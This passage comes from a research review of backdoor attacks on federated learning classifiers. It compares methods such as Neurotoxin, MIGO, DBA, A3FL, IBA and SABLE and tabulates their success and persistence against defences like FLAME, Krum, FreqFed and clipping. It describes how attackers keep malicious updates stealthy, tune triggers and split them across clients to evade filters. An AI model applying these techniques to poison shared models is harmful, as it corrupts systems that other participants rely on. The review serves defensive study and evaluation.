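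Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, compared Neurotoxin with other ways of manipulating updates. One was a new method, MIGO, which keeps each malicious update about as large as an honest one and builds the backdoor gradually. Three of the ten clients in every round were malicious for 300 rounds, after which all clients behaved honestly. Neves tuned each method separately. These are the ASRs on CIFAR-10 when the server clips updates:

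| Backdoor | Update method | Highest | After 100 honest rounds | After 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs as trucks | Model replacement | 91.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Dogs as trucks | PGD | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Dogs as trucks | Neurotoxin | 97.6% | 92.8% | 12.8% |
| Dogs as trucks | MIGO | 97.2% | 92.3% | 47.0% |
| Southwest planes as trucks | Model replacement | 100.0% | 41.5% | 30.5% |
| Southwest planes as trucks | PGD | 99.5% | 81.6% | 45.1% |
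| Southwest planes as trucks | Neurotoxin | 100.0% | 98.5% | 75.5% |
| Southwest planes as trucks | MIGO | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.3% |

The methods' highest ASRs differ by no more than six points, but their backdoors differ much more in how long they last. After 100 honest rounds, the dogs-as-trucks backdoor had vanished under model replacement and was almost intact under Neurotoxin. Every method used the same number of malicious clients and rounds, so extra participation can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't include poisoned data with unmanipulated updates, but model replacement is probably a fair substitute, because clipping cuts a boosted update back to the permitted length. If so, poisoned data were enough to plant the backdoor, and the better update methods made it last.

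Clipping did not prevent any of these backdoors, although it had worked for Sun and colleagues. The obvious difference is that the attacker controlled three clients in ten each round, instead of one in 30.

Neurotoxin's advantage also depends on the defence. FreqFed, which looks for unusual patterns in the updates' frequency spectrum, held its ASR for classifying dogs as trucks to 0.2%. FLShield, which groups similar updates and checks whether each group raises the error on particular classes, held it to 1.0%. Model replacement did better against FreqFed, but through luck. FreqFed rejected every malicious update in 299 of the 300 rounds, but in the other round it accepted all three and rejected every honest update, which was enough to raise the ASR to 89.4%.

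A third backdoor in the study shows why the no-attack arm matters. Neves removed dogs from the honest training data and tried to make the model classify them as cats, which it tended to do even without an attack. Model replacement failed to install this backdoor against FLShield, yet the ASR 600 rounds later was still 68.6%.

### When poisoned data are enough

Nguyen and colleagues' survey compares 16 attacks and lists six as using data poisoning but no model poisoning, which fits poorly with their claim that attackers rarely rely on poisoned data alone. Five of the six need several colluding clients, and the sixth is the edge-case attack. Under the averaging rule, adding malicious clients has the same effect as using a larger multiplier, so collusion may make up for the missing boost in those five attacks.

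Poisoned data alone are rarely enough to implant a backdoor when a single malicious client takes part only occasionally and honest clients hold correct examples of the same inputs. When Neves included one malicious client among the ten in every round and left its training unconstrained, poisoned data alone fully implanted the dogs-as-trucks backdoor. Ordinary accuracy fell substantially during the attack. Limiting the size of the malicious client's updates prevented most of that loss, which made the attack less conspicuous.

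An attacker who rarely participates can still implant a backdoor if it fades slowly. In another of Neves's experiments, the attacker controlled one client in 1,000, and the server picked it about 15 times in 1,000 rounds. By the end, the ASRs for three backdoors ranged from 79% to 97%. If backdoors faded by 5% per round, as in the toy model of averaging, a typical gap of 67 rounds would have erased about 97% of each contribution. The attack used MIGO's limits on the update, but those limits restrict the update's size instead of boosting it.

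DPOT, a 2024 attack, also relies on poisoned data without altering the updates. It tunes the trigger so that the poisoned data change the model very little and the resulting update resembles an honest one. DPOT is therefore a counterexample to the claim that attackers need to manipulate updates, but because it depends on a tuned trigger, it does not show that ordinary poisoned data are enough.

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, studied training without averaging. The model's owner picks one of 100 trainers at a time, and that trainer's result becomes the next version of the model. Malicious trainers can only swap in poisoned data. Nothing dilutes their contribution, but honest trainers gradually erase it, a process Seddik and colleagues call absorption. They fitted their model of this process to experiments on CIFAR-10, using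 a backdoor that took two malicious steps to reach an ASR of 50% and then survived 27 consecutive honest steps.

If $p$ is the chance of picking a malicious trainer, $q = 1 - p$, and $\pi$ is the number of honest steps that the backdoor survives, the expected time until absorption is

$$\mu_A = \frac{1 - q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}}$$

The formula assumes that a single malicious step undoes all the honest progress, which favours the attacker. With $\pi$ = 27 and one trainer in ten malicious, the expected time until absorption is about 181 steps. Planting the backdoor takes an expected 20 to 110 steps, depending on whether honest steps only delay the attacker or send it back to the start. With half the trainers malicious, the expected time until absorption rises to about 537 million steps. In the experiment with half the trainers malicious, honest training sometimes suppressed the backdoor, but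 it kept returning, and the ASR was 99.5%.

Auditing 10% of the steps, and picking trainers less often after they had been caught, reduced the ASR to 7.2%. Federated learning can't easily use this defence, because the server has no access to the data it would need to check a client's training. The experiment supports the idea that dilution is the main obstacle to plain data poisoning, since without averaging, two poisoned steps were enough for the attack to succeed, with no manipulation of the updates.

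### The gap between two kinds of defence

Boosting makes an update stand out, while stealth terms and projection make it blend in. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, build a theory of backdoors on this difference. They describe an attack by its expected deviation, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

$$\delta = \left\lVert \mathbb{E}\left[\bar{\Delta}_{\text{honest}}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\bar{\Delta}_{\text{malicious}}\right] \right\rVert_2$$

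The "anvil" is any defence that filters out unusual updates or limits their influence, and it should work best when $\delta$ is large. The "hammer" repairs the combined model by training it further on a little clean data. It should work best when $\delta$ is small, because a weak backdoor takes little retraining to erase, while a strong one may take so much that accuracy on ordinary inputs suffers.

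Suppose the filter (the anvil) stops every attack with a deviation above 5, and the repair step (the hammer) removes every backdoor with a deviation below 2. The filter would stop an attack at 6. An attack at 1 would pass the filter, but the repair step would remove its backdoor. An attack at 3 would survive both defenses. Better repair that raised the lower threshold from 2 to 5 would close this gap.

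Fenaux and colleagues argue for the two tendencies but do not prove them formally. They conjecture that some pair of defences leaves no gap, and support this with experiments. Their corollary that every anvil defence removes the backdoor once the deviation is large enough also looks too strong. Their own attack breaks median-of-means, which averages the updates in random groups and takes the median of those averages, by making the malicious updates far larger than the honest ones. With two malicious clients out of 20, the ASR was 99.8%. Clipping does not fit the corollary well either, since it shortens a large update without removing it.

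In the experiments, the attacker controlled up to eight of 20 clients and saw every honest update before sending its own, which no ordinary client could do. The hammer was a form of fine-tuning that used 2,000 clean images, fewer than a typical client holds. Fenaux and colleagues counted a defence as broken when the ASR passed 50%. On CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, they found:

| Anvil defence | Malicious clients needed to break it | Needed after adding fine-tuning | ASR with fine-tuning |
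|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME (clustering, clipping and noise) | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% |
| Multi-Metrics (several distance measures) | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% |
| Clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% |

The first three pairs kept the ASR below 50%, and did so again on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 with uneven data. However, an ASR of 35.5% would still be useful to many attackers. Ordinary accuracy with these pairs was 75% to 80%, compared with about 85% for the attacked but undefended model. Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 existing defences but ran only seven of them, expecting the rest to behave similarly.

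Their results also include some of the clearest evidence on whether manipulated updates strengthen a backdoor. Fine-tuning alone removed a plain data-poisoning backdoor planted by one client in 20. When the malicious client also enlarged its updates, the backdoor survived fine-tuning with an attack success rate of 87.5%. Since the number of clients was the same, the enlarged updates made the difference, as the theory predicts.

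The benefit mostly disappeared when the server used both kinds of defence. With eight malicious clients, plain poisoned data and Neurotoxin each reached an ASR of 3% to 4% against the three strongest pairs of defences. Model replacement did no better against two of these pairs but reached 21.7% against the third, Krum with fine-tuning. These were standard attacks that did not adapt to the defence. The results suggest that manipulating updates helps an attacker get around a particular defence more than it strengthens the backdoor in general.

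### A filter that adapts

A fixed threshold gives attackers something to aim for. *FAROS* therefore describes a filter whose sensitivity changes from round to round. The server normalises the updates, then raises the size of each component to a power $\varphi_t$ while keeping its sign. This exaggerates the differences between large and small components. For example, 0.5 is five times 0.1, but after squaring, the ratio is 25. The power depends on $D_t$, a measure of how much the updates differ in direction:

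$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-k D_t}$$

The power is high when the updates are very similar, which makes a small hidden difference easier to see, and falls towards 1 when they vary widely, which protects honest clients with unusual data. The server then finds a core group of clients whose updates agree most closely and averages the updates nearest to the centre of that group.

According to the paper's main table, FAROS kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 4% on both datasets against model replacement, constrain-and-scale and the edge-case attack with PGD. Scope, an earlier filter with a fixed power, did almost as well in most cases. FAROS's largest improvement over Scope was against the edge-case attack on EMNIST, where the table gives an ASR of 16.1% for Scope and 3.8% for FAROS. The paper's text gives 6.1% and 5.8% instead, which would reduce the improvement from 12 percentage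 points to less than one.

The paper also claims synergy between the two parts of the defence, and reports all four arms needed to test this. Against the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 6.0% with Scope, 8.2% with only the adaptive power, 6.9% with only the core group and 4.4% with both. Each part raised the ASR when added alone, but adding both lowered it, an interaction that no change of scale could remove. The synergy could easily be noise, though, because the differences are only a few points and the reported figures are inconsistent. Scope's ASR for this same test is 5.1% in one table and 6.0% in another, and the text gives 5.4% for the full defence instead of 4.4%.

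None of the attacks was adapted to the new filter. FAROS also has no repair step, so if Fenaux and colleagues are right, a malicious update that stays close enough to the honest ones should still pass the filter.

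## Triggers and model changes optimised together

With a fixed trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image, the attacker can only change the model. An attacker who can also tune the trigger can look for one that the model almost responds to already, so that training has less to change. In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020) claim that changes to the trigger and to the model strengthen each other, an effect they call "mutual reinforcement".

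### A joint attack on one model

The study concerns a single model outside federated learning. The adversary poisons a model, persuades someone to adopt it, perhaps by offering it as a free pre-trained model, and later feeds it altered inputs. In lightly adapted notation, the adversary's objective is

$$\min_{\theta \in \mathcal{F}_\delta(\theta_0)} \; \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\left[\min_{x \in \mathcal{F}_\epsilon(x_0)} \ell(x, t; \theta)\right]$$

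Here $\theta_0$ is the clean model, and $x_0$ is an input that the adversary wants misclassified as class $t$. The loss $\ell$ is small when the model assigns high probability to $t$. The set $\mathcal{F}_\epsilon$ limits how far the input may change, and $\mathcal{F}_\delta$ limits how much the model's outputs on other inputs may change.

The adversary has three aims: efficacy (the model gives the wrong answer), fidelity (the input still looks like the original) and specificity (other inputs are unaffected). It can fully achieve any two, but not all three. For example, if it leaves the input unchanged, it has to change the model, which can affect the model's output on other inputs. A backdoor is the special case in which every input receives the same alteration, the trigger, and has the same target class.

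The adversary cannot solve for the input and the model at once, so it alternates between them. It holds the model fixed and alters the input to lower the loss. Then it holds the input fixed and retrains the model on the original data mixed with copies of the altered input. The process usually settles within 20 repetitions.

Pang and colleagues tested joint optimisation on four image datasets, using 1,000 test images from each and a random target class for each image. For traffic signs, they required 90% confidence in the target class. When the joint attack could change the input by 5% of the amount an input-only attack needs, it did over 48% less damage to other inputs than a model-only attack. On CIFAR-10, allowing 10% of the model-only attack's damage reduced the required input change by 37%.

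These figures convert into the combination index from pharmacology, which is below 1 when there is synergy. The index is about 0.05 + 0.52 = 0.57 for traffic signs and 0.10 + 0.63 = 0.73 for CIFAR-10. The practical gain was small. The model-only attack on traffic signs lowered accuracy on other inputs by 0.27 percentage points, and the joint attack made that drop about 0.13 points smaller.

A second experiment fixed how much the input and the model could change, then measured the model's confidence in the target class. For photographs of skin lesions, confidence was about 25% with the input-only attack, 40% with the model-only attack and over 80% with the joint attack. The joint result exceeds what the two attacks would produce if their effects added (at most 65%) or were independent (55%). On the odds scale, it counts as synergy only if the clean model's confidence in the target class was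 above about 5%. The joint attack also used both the input and model allowances, while the others used one each, so the first experiment is better evidence.

### Where the reinforcement comes from

The paper's explanation is geometric and starts with an input at distance $h$ from the boundary between two classes. An input-only attack moves the input across the boundary. A model-only attack makes the boundary bulge outwards until it reaches the input, and any other input inside the bulge changes class too. Pang and colleagues treat the bulge as a spherical cap and use its volume to measure the damage.

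In a joint attack, the input moves a fraction $z$ of the way, so the bulge only has to reach a height of $(1-z)h$. Its volume shrinks faster than its height. In three dimensions, a shallow bulge of half the height has about a quarter of the volume, which gives an index of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. In 50 dimensions, moving the input 5% of the way removes about 73% of the volume. Pang and colleagues prove that, in this model, the fraction of the volume removed is always larger than the fraction of the way the input moves.

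But the input covers $zh$ and the boundary covers $(1-z)h$, which add up to $h$, so neither change helps the other cover the distance. The synergy comes from measuring the damage by volume. If it were measured by height, the index would be exactly 1. Volume is a sensible measure for an adversary who wants to preserve accuracy on other inputs. However, a server in federated learning more often checks the length of an update, and the analysis does not cover how that length grows with the bulge.

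The paper also applies joint tuning to TrojanNN, an earlier backdoor attack that tunes the trigger once and then retrains the model. Retraining can shift the neurons that the trigger was tuned to activate. Alternating between the two steps raised the ASR by 39 percentage points in one traffic-sign test and by 36 points in one CIFAR-10 test. Because both versions tune the trigger and retrain the model, these gains show the benefit of coordinating the two steps but not how much each step contributes.

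The joint attack also resisted defences aimed at only one part of it. Retraining the skin-lesion model on adversarial inputs kept the success rate of ordinary adversarial attacks below 40%, but the joint attack still succeeded nearly 80% of the time with a perturbation about 30 times smaller. A detector that examined both the model and the input did only slightly better than one that examined the input alone.

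### A model that keeps moving

An attacker who controls a few clients cannot freely retrain the shared model, because averaging dilutes the attacker's changes. Averaging does not dilute the trigger, which the attacker applies at full strength when using the model. A well-chosen trigger should therefore matter more in federated learning than in Pang and colleagues' setting. But honest clients keep changing the model, so a trigger tuned to the current version may not suit the next one. Similarly, Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that fixed triggers often fail as global training proceeds.

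*A3FL* (2023) describes an attack that tunes the trigger for future models as well as the current one. The attacker trains a stand-in for a future shared model that resists the backdoor, and looks for a trigger that works on both the stand-in and the current model. Suppose one trigger succeeds on 95% of images now but would succeed on only 40% after honest participants train the model further, while another succeeds on 85% now and would succeed on 80% later. An attacker tuning only for the current model would choose the first, while one using A3FL would favour the second. The paper reports that the resulting backdoor lasts much longer than those of earlier attacks.

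The attacker can also plan ahead by changing its updates. In *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) fixed the trigger in advance and used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to teach a program to choose how malicious clients train and adjust their updates. They trained it in a simulation of federated learning built from the attacker's own data. Its reward depended on accuracy on both ordinary and triggered inputs over many rounds, so it could learn to choose updates that gave a weaker result in one round but a stronger one later.

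When attacks were limited to the first 100 rounds, the learned attack still had an ASR of 80% at round 300, while Neurotoxin and two other attacks had fallen below 40%. A backdoor can therefore persist without a learned trigger. The learned attack also reached an ASR of almost 100% against Krum, the median rule and a limit on update length, and it got past two repair methods. But the attacker knew which defence the server used and could practise against it, an advantage the older attacks did not have. The experiments compared whole attacks, so they do not show whether the learned training settings and the learned update adjustments reinforce each other.

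Learned triggers make a backdoor's effect harder to measure because they may work even on an unpoisoned model. A small pattern that pushes many images towards one class is an ordinary adversarial attack. If a learned trigger has an attack success rate (ASR) of 60% on a clean model and 95% after poisoning, the backdoor adds only 35 points. The 60% may also survive after the malicious clients leave, since it doesn't depend on a backdoor that honest training could erase. A four-arm test should therefore include the learned trigger on a clean model.

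### Removing one part at a time

*Poisoning with Cerberus*, by Lyu, Han and colleagues, describes CerP, which comes close to a joint attack by a few clients. The malicious clients tune a shared trigger, keeping it close to its original form, so that their models can learn it with little change. They also penalise the distance between each poisoned model and the one the same client would have trained honestly. Another term in the training objective makes their updates differ from one another, to avoid defences that detect groups of similar updates.

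The paper's theory suggests that the first two parts should work together. How much a backdoor must change the model depends on how far a triggered image is from one that the clean model would already assign to the target class. Tuning the trigger reduces this distance, so a tight limit on the update should leave more of the backdoor intact. If the distance were zero, the attacker wouldn't need to poison the model, although Lyu and colleagues think this is hard to achieve in practice.

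They tested the attack with and without each part, on clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) and loan records (LOAN). At most four malicious clients took part in any round. The "both" column below combines the tuned trigger and the update limit, without the third term.

| Data | Server's rule | ASR, update limit only | ASR, tuned trigger only | ASR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Krum | 64.7% | 62.5% | 94.8% |
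| Fashion-MNIST | Multi-Krum | 70.4% | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Bulyan (selection and trimming) | 73.0% | 85.2% | 85.8% |
| LOAN | Krum | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LOAN | Multi-Krum | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The loan results come close to a full two-by-two design, because the paper also tested a simple attack with neither part, which had an ASR of 0% against both rules. The four results are 0, 0, 100 and 100, so the interaction term is zero. The tuned trigger accounts for the whole increase, though an ASR of 100% leaves no room to show any further help from the update limit. Against Krum on Fashion-MNIST, each part clearly helps, raising the ASR by about 30 points when added to the other. The combination would be synergistic under an additive model only if an attack with neither part had an ASR above 32%, and the ablation does not include such an attack. Against the other two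 rules, the update limit added less than a point.

None of the 13 defences tested stopped the full attack. Its lowest ASR on CIFAR-100 was 81.8%, against a rule based on the geometric median. The same simple attack had ASRs of 57% to 92% in these tests, so some of the defences were weak even against the simple attack.

*IBA*, published by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues in 2023, tested adding update manipulation to a learned trigger. The attack trains a small network to generate a faint pattern for each image. The malicious client waits until the patterns work well on its own copy of the model before planting the backdoor. It can then keep its update small by projection, or combine projection with boosting.

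| Data | Server's rule | ASR, learned trigger | ASR, with projection | ASR, with projection and boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No defence | 85.6% | 83.8% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Krum | 27.1% | 50.3% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 79.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | RLR | 63.9% | 65.1% | 47.1% |
| MNIST | Krum | 14.1% | 87.5% | 17.3% |
| MNIST | RLR | 12.6% | 18.7% | 30.0% |

Robust learning rate (RLR) reverses the change to any weight when too few clients agree on its direction. Across the 21 pairs of dataset and server rule, projection raised the ASR in 11 and lowered it in ten. Most differences were small, but four gains exceeded 15 points, two of them against Krum. Projection therefore helps a learned trigger get past particular filters. The comparison cannot show synergy between the two, because it did not include a fixed trigger, which projection might help just as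 much.

RLR kept the ASR at or below 30% on MNIST but lowered ordinary accuracy by about ten points. Krum kept the ASR to 14% and 17% in two of its three MNIST tests. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to Krum replacing the shared model with a single client's model each round, which causes jumps that make it hard for the trigger generator to learn. Their explanation supports the concern about a moving model. Neither rule worked on Tiny ImageNet, a harder task with 200 classes, where the ASR stayed above 85%.

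IBA's backdoors also lasted well. On MNIST, the attack kept 99% of its ASR 250 rounds after the malicious client left, while an attack that divided a fixed trigger among four clients kept 39%. IBA used fewer malicious clients, so the number of clients can't explain its advantage. This comparison doesn't rule out that the learned trigger worked partly as an ordinary adversarial attack. Adding Neurotoxin to IBA made the backdoor fade faster.

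### Separating the backdoor from the main task

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that triggers resembling adversarial perturbations are a poor basis for a lasting backdoor. Such a trigger only has to push an image across a class boundary, and honest training keeps moving those boundaries. Their attack, EDBA, instead looks for the trigger that most changes the model's output:

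$$T^* = \arg\max_T \sum_x d\big(f(x+T),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for image $x$, $f(x+T)$ is its output when trigger $T$ is added, and $d$ measures how much the two outputs differ in direction. The malicious client then trains its model to link this distinctive response to the target class, with a penalty for moving too far from the shared model. The client updates the trigger as the shared model changes. Honest updates should interfere less with a backdoor that depends on a response ordinary images don't produce.

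In tests on CIFAR-10, the ASR was at least 99.7% with no defence and against each of six defences. A3FL did equally well, with an ASR of at least 99.9% throughout. According to the paper's text, FLAME and FreqFed easily weaken earlier attacks, including A3FL, but its table lists an ASR of 100% for A3FL against both. These success rates therefore provide no evidence that separating the tasks works better than A3FL's approach.

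Some defences worked against other attacks in the same tests. FLAME held IBA's success rate to 21.3% and FreqFed held it to 17.0%, although ordinary accuracy was only 64% and 81% in those runs, compared with about 93% in most others. Clipping held the success rates of boosting and Neurotoxin with fixed triggers to about 10%, but all three attacks with learned triggers exceeded 99% against it. This suggests that a learned trigger helps the attacker when the server limits update length, although the attacks also differed in other ways.

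Wang and colleagues also added their trigger method to Neurotoxin and A3FL. It raised Neurotoxin's ASR and made it persist longer, and it made A3FL's backdoor take hold faster and stay stronger. They call the methods complementary, which is fair if they mean that the trigger method adds something to each. Showing synergy would require evidence that the trigger method adds more with Neurotoxin than without it. They also say that the gains need no extra attacker resources, but acknowledge elsewhere that searching for triggers takes more computation.

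In their experiments, Krum worked better as a defence when clients held similar data, presumably because malicious updates stood out more. Tracking clients' behaviour identified attackers only after they had planted the backdoor. Wang and colleagues report early evidence that a server could then remove the backdoor by storing older versions of the model and undoing a client's influence once that client is caught, but this would require substantial resources at scale.

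In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) pursue a similar separation by changing only the model. Their attack, SABLE, uses realistic triggers, such as sunglasses on a face or a small blue cap above a stop sign. An image-editing model produces these from text instructions, so the attacker cannot tune them pixel by pixel. Instead, malicious clients train on pairs of images with and without the trigger, and push apart the model's internal representations of the two images in each pair. They also limit how far their models move from the shared model and, like Neurotoxin, avoid changing the weights most important for clean data.

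The comparison attack used the same kind of poisoned data without these three additions or boosting. Two of the eight clients were malicious, and every client took part in every round.

| Task and network | Server's rule | ASR, comparison attack | ASR, SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet-18 | FedAvg | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| Hair colour, ResNet-18 | Multi-Krum | 52.1% | 84.5% |
| Hair colour, ResNet-18 | FLAME | 59.3% | 59.8% |
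| Hair colour, ResNet-18 | FilterFL | 62.1% | 87.8% |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | Multi-Krum | 63.4% | 98.4% |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | FLAME | 98.8% | 99.4% |

The additions helped most against Multi-Krum and FilterFL, a 2025 defence designed to isolate the backdoor components of updates. The four-point gain under FedAvg is smaller than the variation between runs. Against Multi-Krum on the hair-colour task, the backdoor was stronger but clean accuracy fell from 89.9% to 79.5%, which a server with a test set might detect.

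The comparison removes all three additions at once, so it shows only that they help as a group. Herath and colleagues also varied the weights on separation and on distance from the shared model. In both cases, the ASR rose as the weight increased from small to moderate, then fell when it became too large. Each term therefore helps at a moderate weight, but varying them separately does not show whether they reinforce each other.

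On the hair-colour task with ResNet-18, FLAME was the only defence that removed most of the additions' benefit, although an ASR of about 60% is still a serious failure. With VGG-16 on the same task, SABLE reached an ASR of 80.2% against FLAME.

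## More malicious clients and split triggers

Boosted updates and tuned triggers make each malicious client more effective. An attacker can also strengthen the backdoor by adding more malicious clients, but this is not evidence of synergy. Research since 2020 has built on the claim that a group of malicious clients can do better by splitting the trigger, so that each client plants only one piece of it. However, the experiments behind this claim changed the number of malicious clients as well as the trigger.

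### The distributed backdoor attack

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distributed backdoor attack. For handwritten digits, the trigger is four white bars, each one pixel high and four wide, close together in the top left corner of the image. Each of four malicious clients adds a different bar to some of its training images and labels those images "2". No client trains on all four bars together, but the attacker puts all four on the images given to the finished model. The method also works on tables, such as loan records, where three malicious clients each alter two of six features.

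In the multi-shot version of the attack, the malicious clients join every round and the backdoor builds up gradually. In the single-shot version, each malicious client takes part once and scales up its update, by a factor of 100 for images. In the digit experiments, the four malicious clients sent their single-shot updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. In the comparison attack, a single client with the whole trigger sent its only update in round 18.

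Xie and colleagues reported that DBA was stronger, longer-lasting and stealthier than the single attacker. It had a higher ASR in every multi-shot test. In the single-shot test on digits, both attacks worked at first, but 50 rounds later the ASR was 89% for DBA and 21% for the single attacker. DBA also did better against the robust aggregation rules RFA, which replaces the average with an approximate geometric median, and FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients that keep sending similar updates. Against FoolsGold on digits, DBA reached an ASR of 91.6% by round 30, when the single attacker had reached 2.9%.

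The claim that DBA is stealthier is plausible because a client that learns a smaller pattern may need to change its model less. On the digits, the DBA clients' updates were an average of 1.0 to 1.5 from the geometric median, compared with 2.6 for the single attacker's.

### Four attackers against one

Xie and colleagues matched the total number of trigger pixels to make the comparison fair. Suppose each malicious client poisons 20 images in a batch of 64, as in the digit experiments. Four clients with a four-pixel bar each alter 4 × 20 × 4 = 320 pixels, and one client with all four bars also alters 20 × 16 = 320. But DBA still has 80 poisoned images instead of 20 and four malicious updates instead of one.

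On digits, FoolsGold gave each DBA client about the same weight as the single attacker, so the four DBA clients had a combined weight of 3.98, compared with 1.00 for the single attacker. On CIFAR-10, the totals were 1.82 and 0.79. Xie and colleagues attribute DBA's success against FoolsGold to this larger combined weight. The larger weight comes from having more clients, so it would presumably also help four clients that each used the whole trigger.

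An appendix to the same paper comes closer to an equal comparison. The single attacker injected its backdoor as many times as the DBA group did, with proportionally fewer poisoned examples each time. When the attacker poisoned a smaller fraction of each batch, DBA did better on the loan and digit datasets, but the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. When the attacker instead used a smaller part of its dataset each time, DBA's backdoor lasted longer. Xie and colleagues call the first test not totally fair, because one client attacks several times while each DBA client attacks once. That objection makes sense if malicious clients are scarce, but it doesn't matter for testing whether splitting the trigger helps.

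### Attacks with more pieces and more clients

FCBA, short for "full combination backdoor attack", gives each client a different combination of pieces. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, use every combination except none of the pieces and all of them, so a trigger with $m$ pieces needs

$$M = 2^m - 2$$

malicious clients. With four pieces there are four single pieces, six pairs and four triples, which makes 14 clients. The idea is that the model learns how the pieces relate to one another and so forms a more complete picture of the trigger.

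FCBA's backdoor lasted longer than DBA's. After 120 benign rounds, its ASR was 35 points higher on handwritten digits, 9 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 57 points higher on traffic signs, where DBA's ASR had fallen to 1.0%. Liu and colleagues also matched the number of trigger pixels between the two attacks. FCBA's poisoned images carry two pieces on average and come from 14 clients, while DBA's carry one piece and come from four, so each DBA client had to poison seven times as many images per batch. This gave DBA twice as many poisoned images in total, but FCBA had 14 boosted updates while DBA had four.

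The matching may also have hurt DBA on CIFAR-10, where it meant poisoning 14 of the 64 images in each batch. Xie and colleagues had poisoned five per batch, and they found that the ASR falls when a client poisons too much of its data.

Because the extra rounds might explain FCBA's persistence, Liu and colleagues ran two more versions of DBA with 14 injections, one with four clients and one with 14. They concluded that combining pieces of the trigger and spreading the poison over more rounds both improve persistence, but that the effect of spreading it over more clients is uncertain. These controls make FCBA's result more convincing than DBA's, although none of them gave 14 clients the whole trigger.

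SADBA, a 2025 successor, adapts the trigger pieces and the malicious clients' training instead of using fixed patterns. Its main result is a minimum percentage of malicious clients, but Lian and colleagues point out that this is a share of all clients, not of those in a given round. The paper also describes client sampling inconsistently for its larger setting of 500 clients, so it is unclear how many malicious updates the attack needs. SADBA is designed with two backdoor detectors in mind, but the paper does not test it against a broad set of defences.

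### Separating the clients from the split

The missing comparison is simple. It gives the whole trigger to the same number of clients as the split attack uses. None of the 19 attack studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed had made it, so they ran it themselves. They define the attacker's budget as

$$\mathcal{B} = (|\mathcal{M}|,\, U,\, P,\, \Omega,\, Q)$$

where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of malicious clients, $U$ the number of malicious updates they submit, $P$ the number of poisoned samples behind those updates, $\Omega$ the updates' total weight in the average and $Q$ the number of trigger pixels. Two attacks are "update-matched" if they have the same $U$, $P$ and $\Omega$, and "pixel-matched" if they have the same $U$ and $Q$. A split trigger and a whole one cannot match in both ways, because an image with one piece out of four has a quarter of the pixels. The experiment therefore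 includes a control for each kind of matching. The budgets below are relative to arm B.

| Arm | Malicious clients | Trigger on each poisoned image | Updates and weight | Poisoned images | Trigger pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Whole | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 4 | Whole | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | One piece | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| B, pixel-matched to C | 4 | Whole | 1 | 1/4 | About 1/4 |

The resource effect is the ASR of B minus that of A, and the composition effect is the ASR of C minus that of B. DBA's original comparison was between C and A, which measures the sum of the two:

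$$Y(C) - Y(A) = \underbrace{[Y(B) - Y(A)]}_{\text{resource}} + \underbrace{[Y(C) - Y(B)]}_{\text{composition}}$$

Each simulation had 100 clients. In each round, the server picked ten and combined their updates with FedAvg. In the main setting, the attack lasted 200 rounds and malicious clients had the same chance of selection as the others, so four of them would send about 80 updates. In a second setting, they joined every round of a 20-round attack, which gives the same total. They then left, and 100 benign rounds followed. The malicious clients did not boost their updates. The arms used the same clients, data and sampling sequence.

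The study had 875 runs in total. The table gives ASRs for the main setting, averaged over five random seeds, at the end of the attack and after the 100 benign rounds. An MLP is a plain network without special handling of images, and a CNN is a small convolutional network, which detects local patterns.

| Data and network | One attacker, whole trigger (A) | Four attackers, whole trigger (B) | Four attackers, one piece each (C) |
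|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 86.7% → 81.6% | 99.3% → 97.5% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| MNIST, CNN | 41.5% → 18.4% | 92.0% → 67.3% | 36.0% → 29.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 63.9% → 62.3% | 97.8% → 96.1% | 99.4% → 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN | 29.9% → 19.0% | 94.4% → 79.3% | 40.6% → 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5% → 17.2% | 87.0% → 53.2% | 86.4% → 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3% → 23.7% | 81.1% → 60.8% | 75.4% → 44.3% |

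The ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 show why comparing a split trigger with a single attacker confounds the effect of splitting with the effect of adding malicious clients. At the end of the attack, four clients with one piece each beat the single attacker by 34.9 points, and four clients with the whole trigger beat it by 35.5 points. The composition effect, which is the difference due to splitting, was therefore −0.6 points. After the benign rounds it was −9.6 points, which means the split backdoor faded faster.

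Adding attackers raised the ASR in every seed of all 30 comparisons that tested it. The average gain ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 points, and the largest came from comparing 14 attackers with one. With four attackers, the largest average gain was 64.6 points.

### Tuning and DBA's original setting

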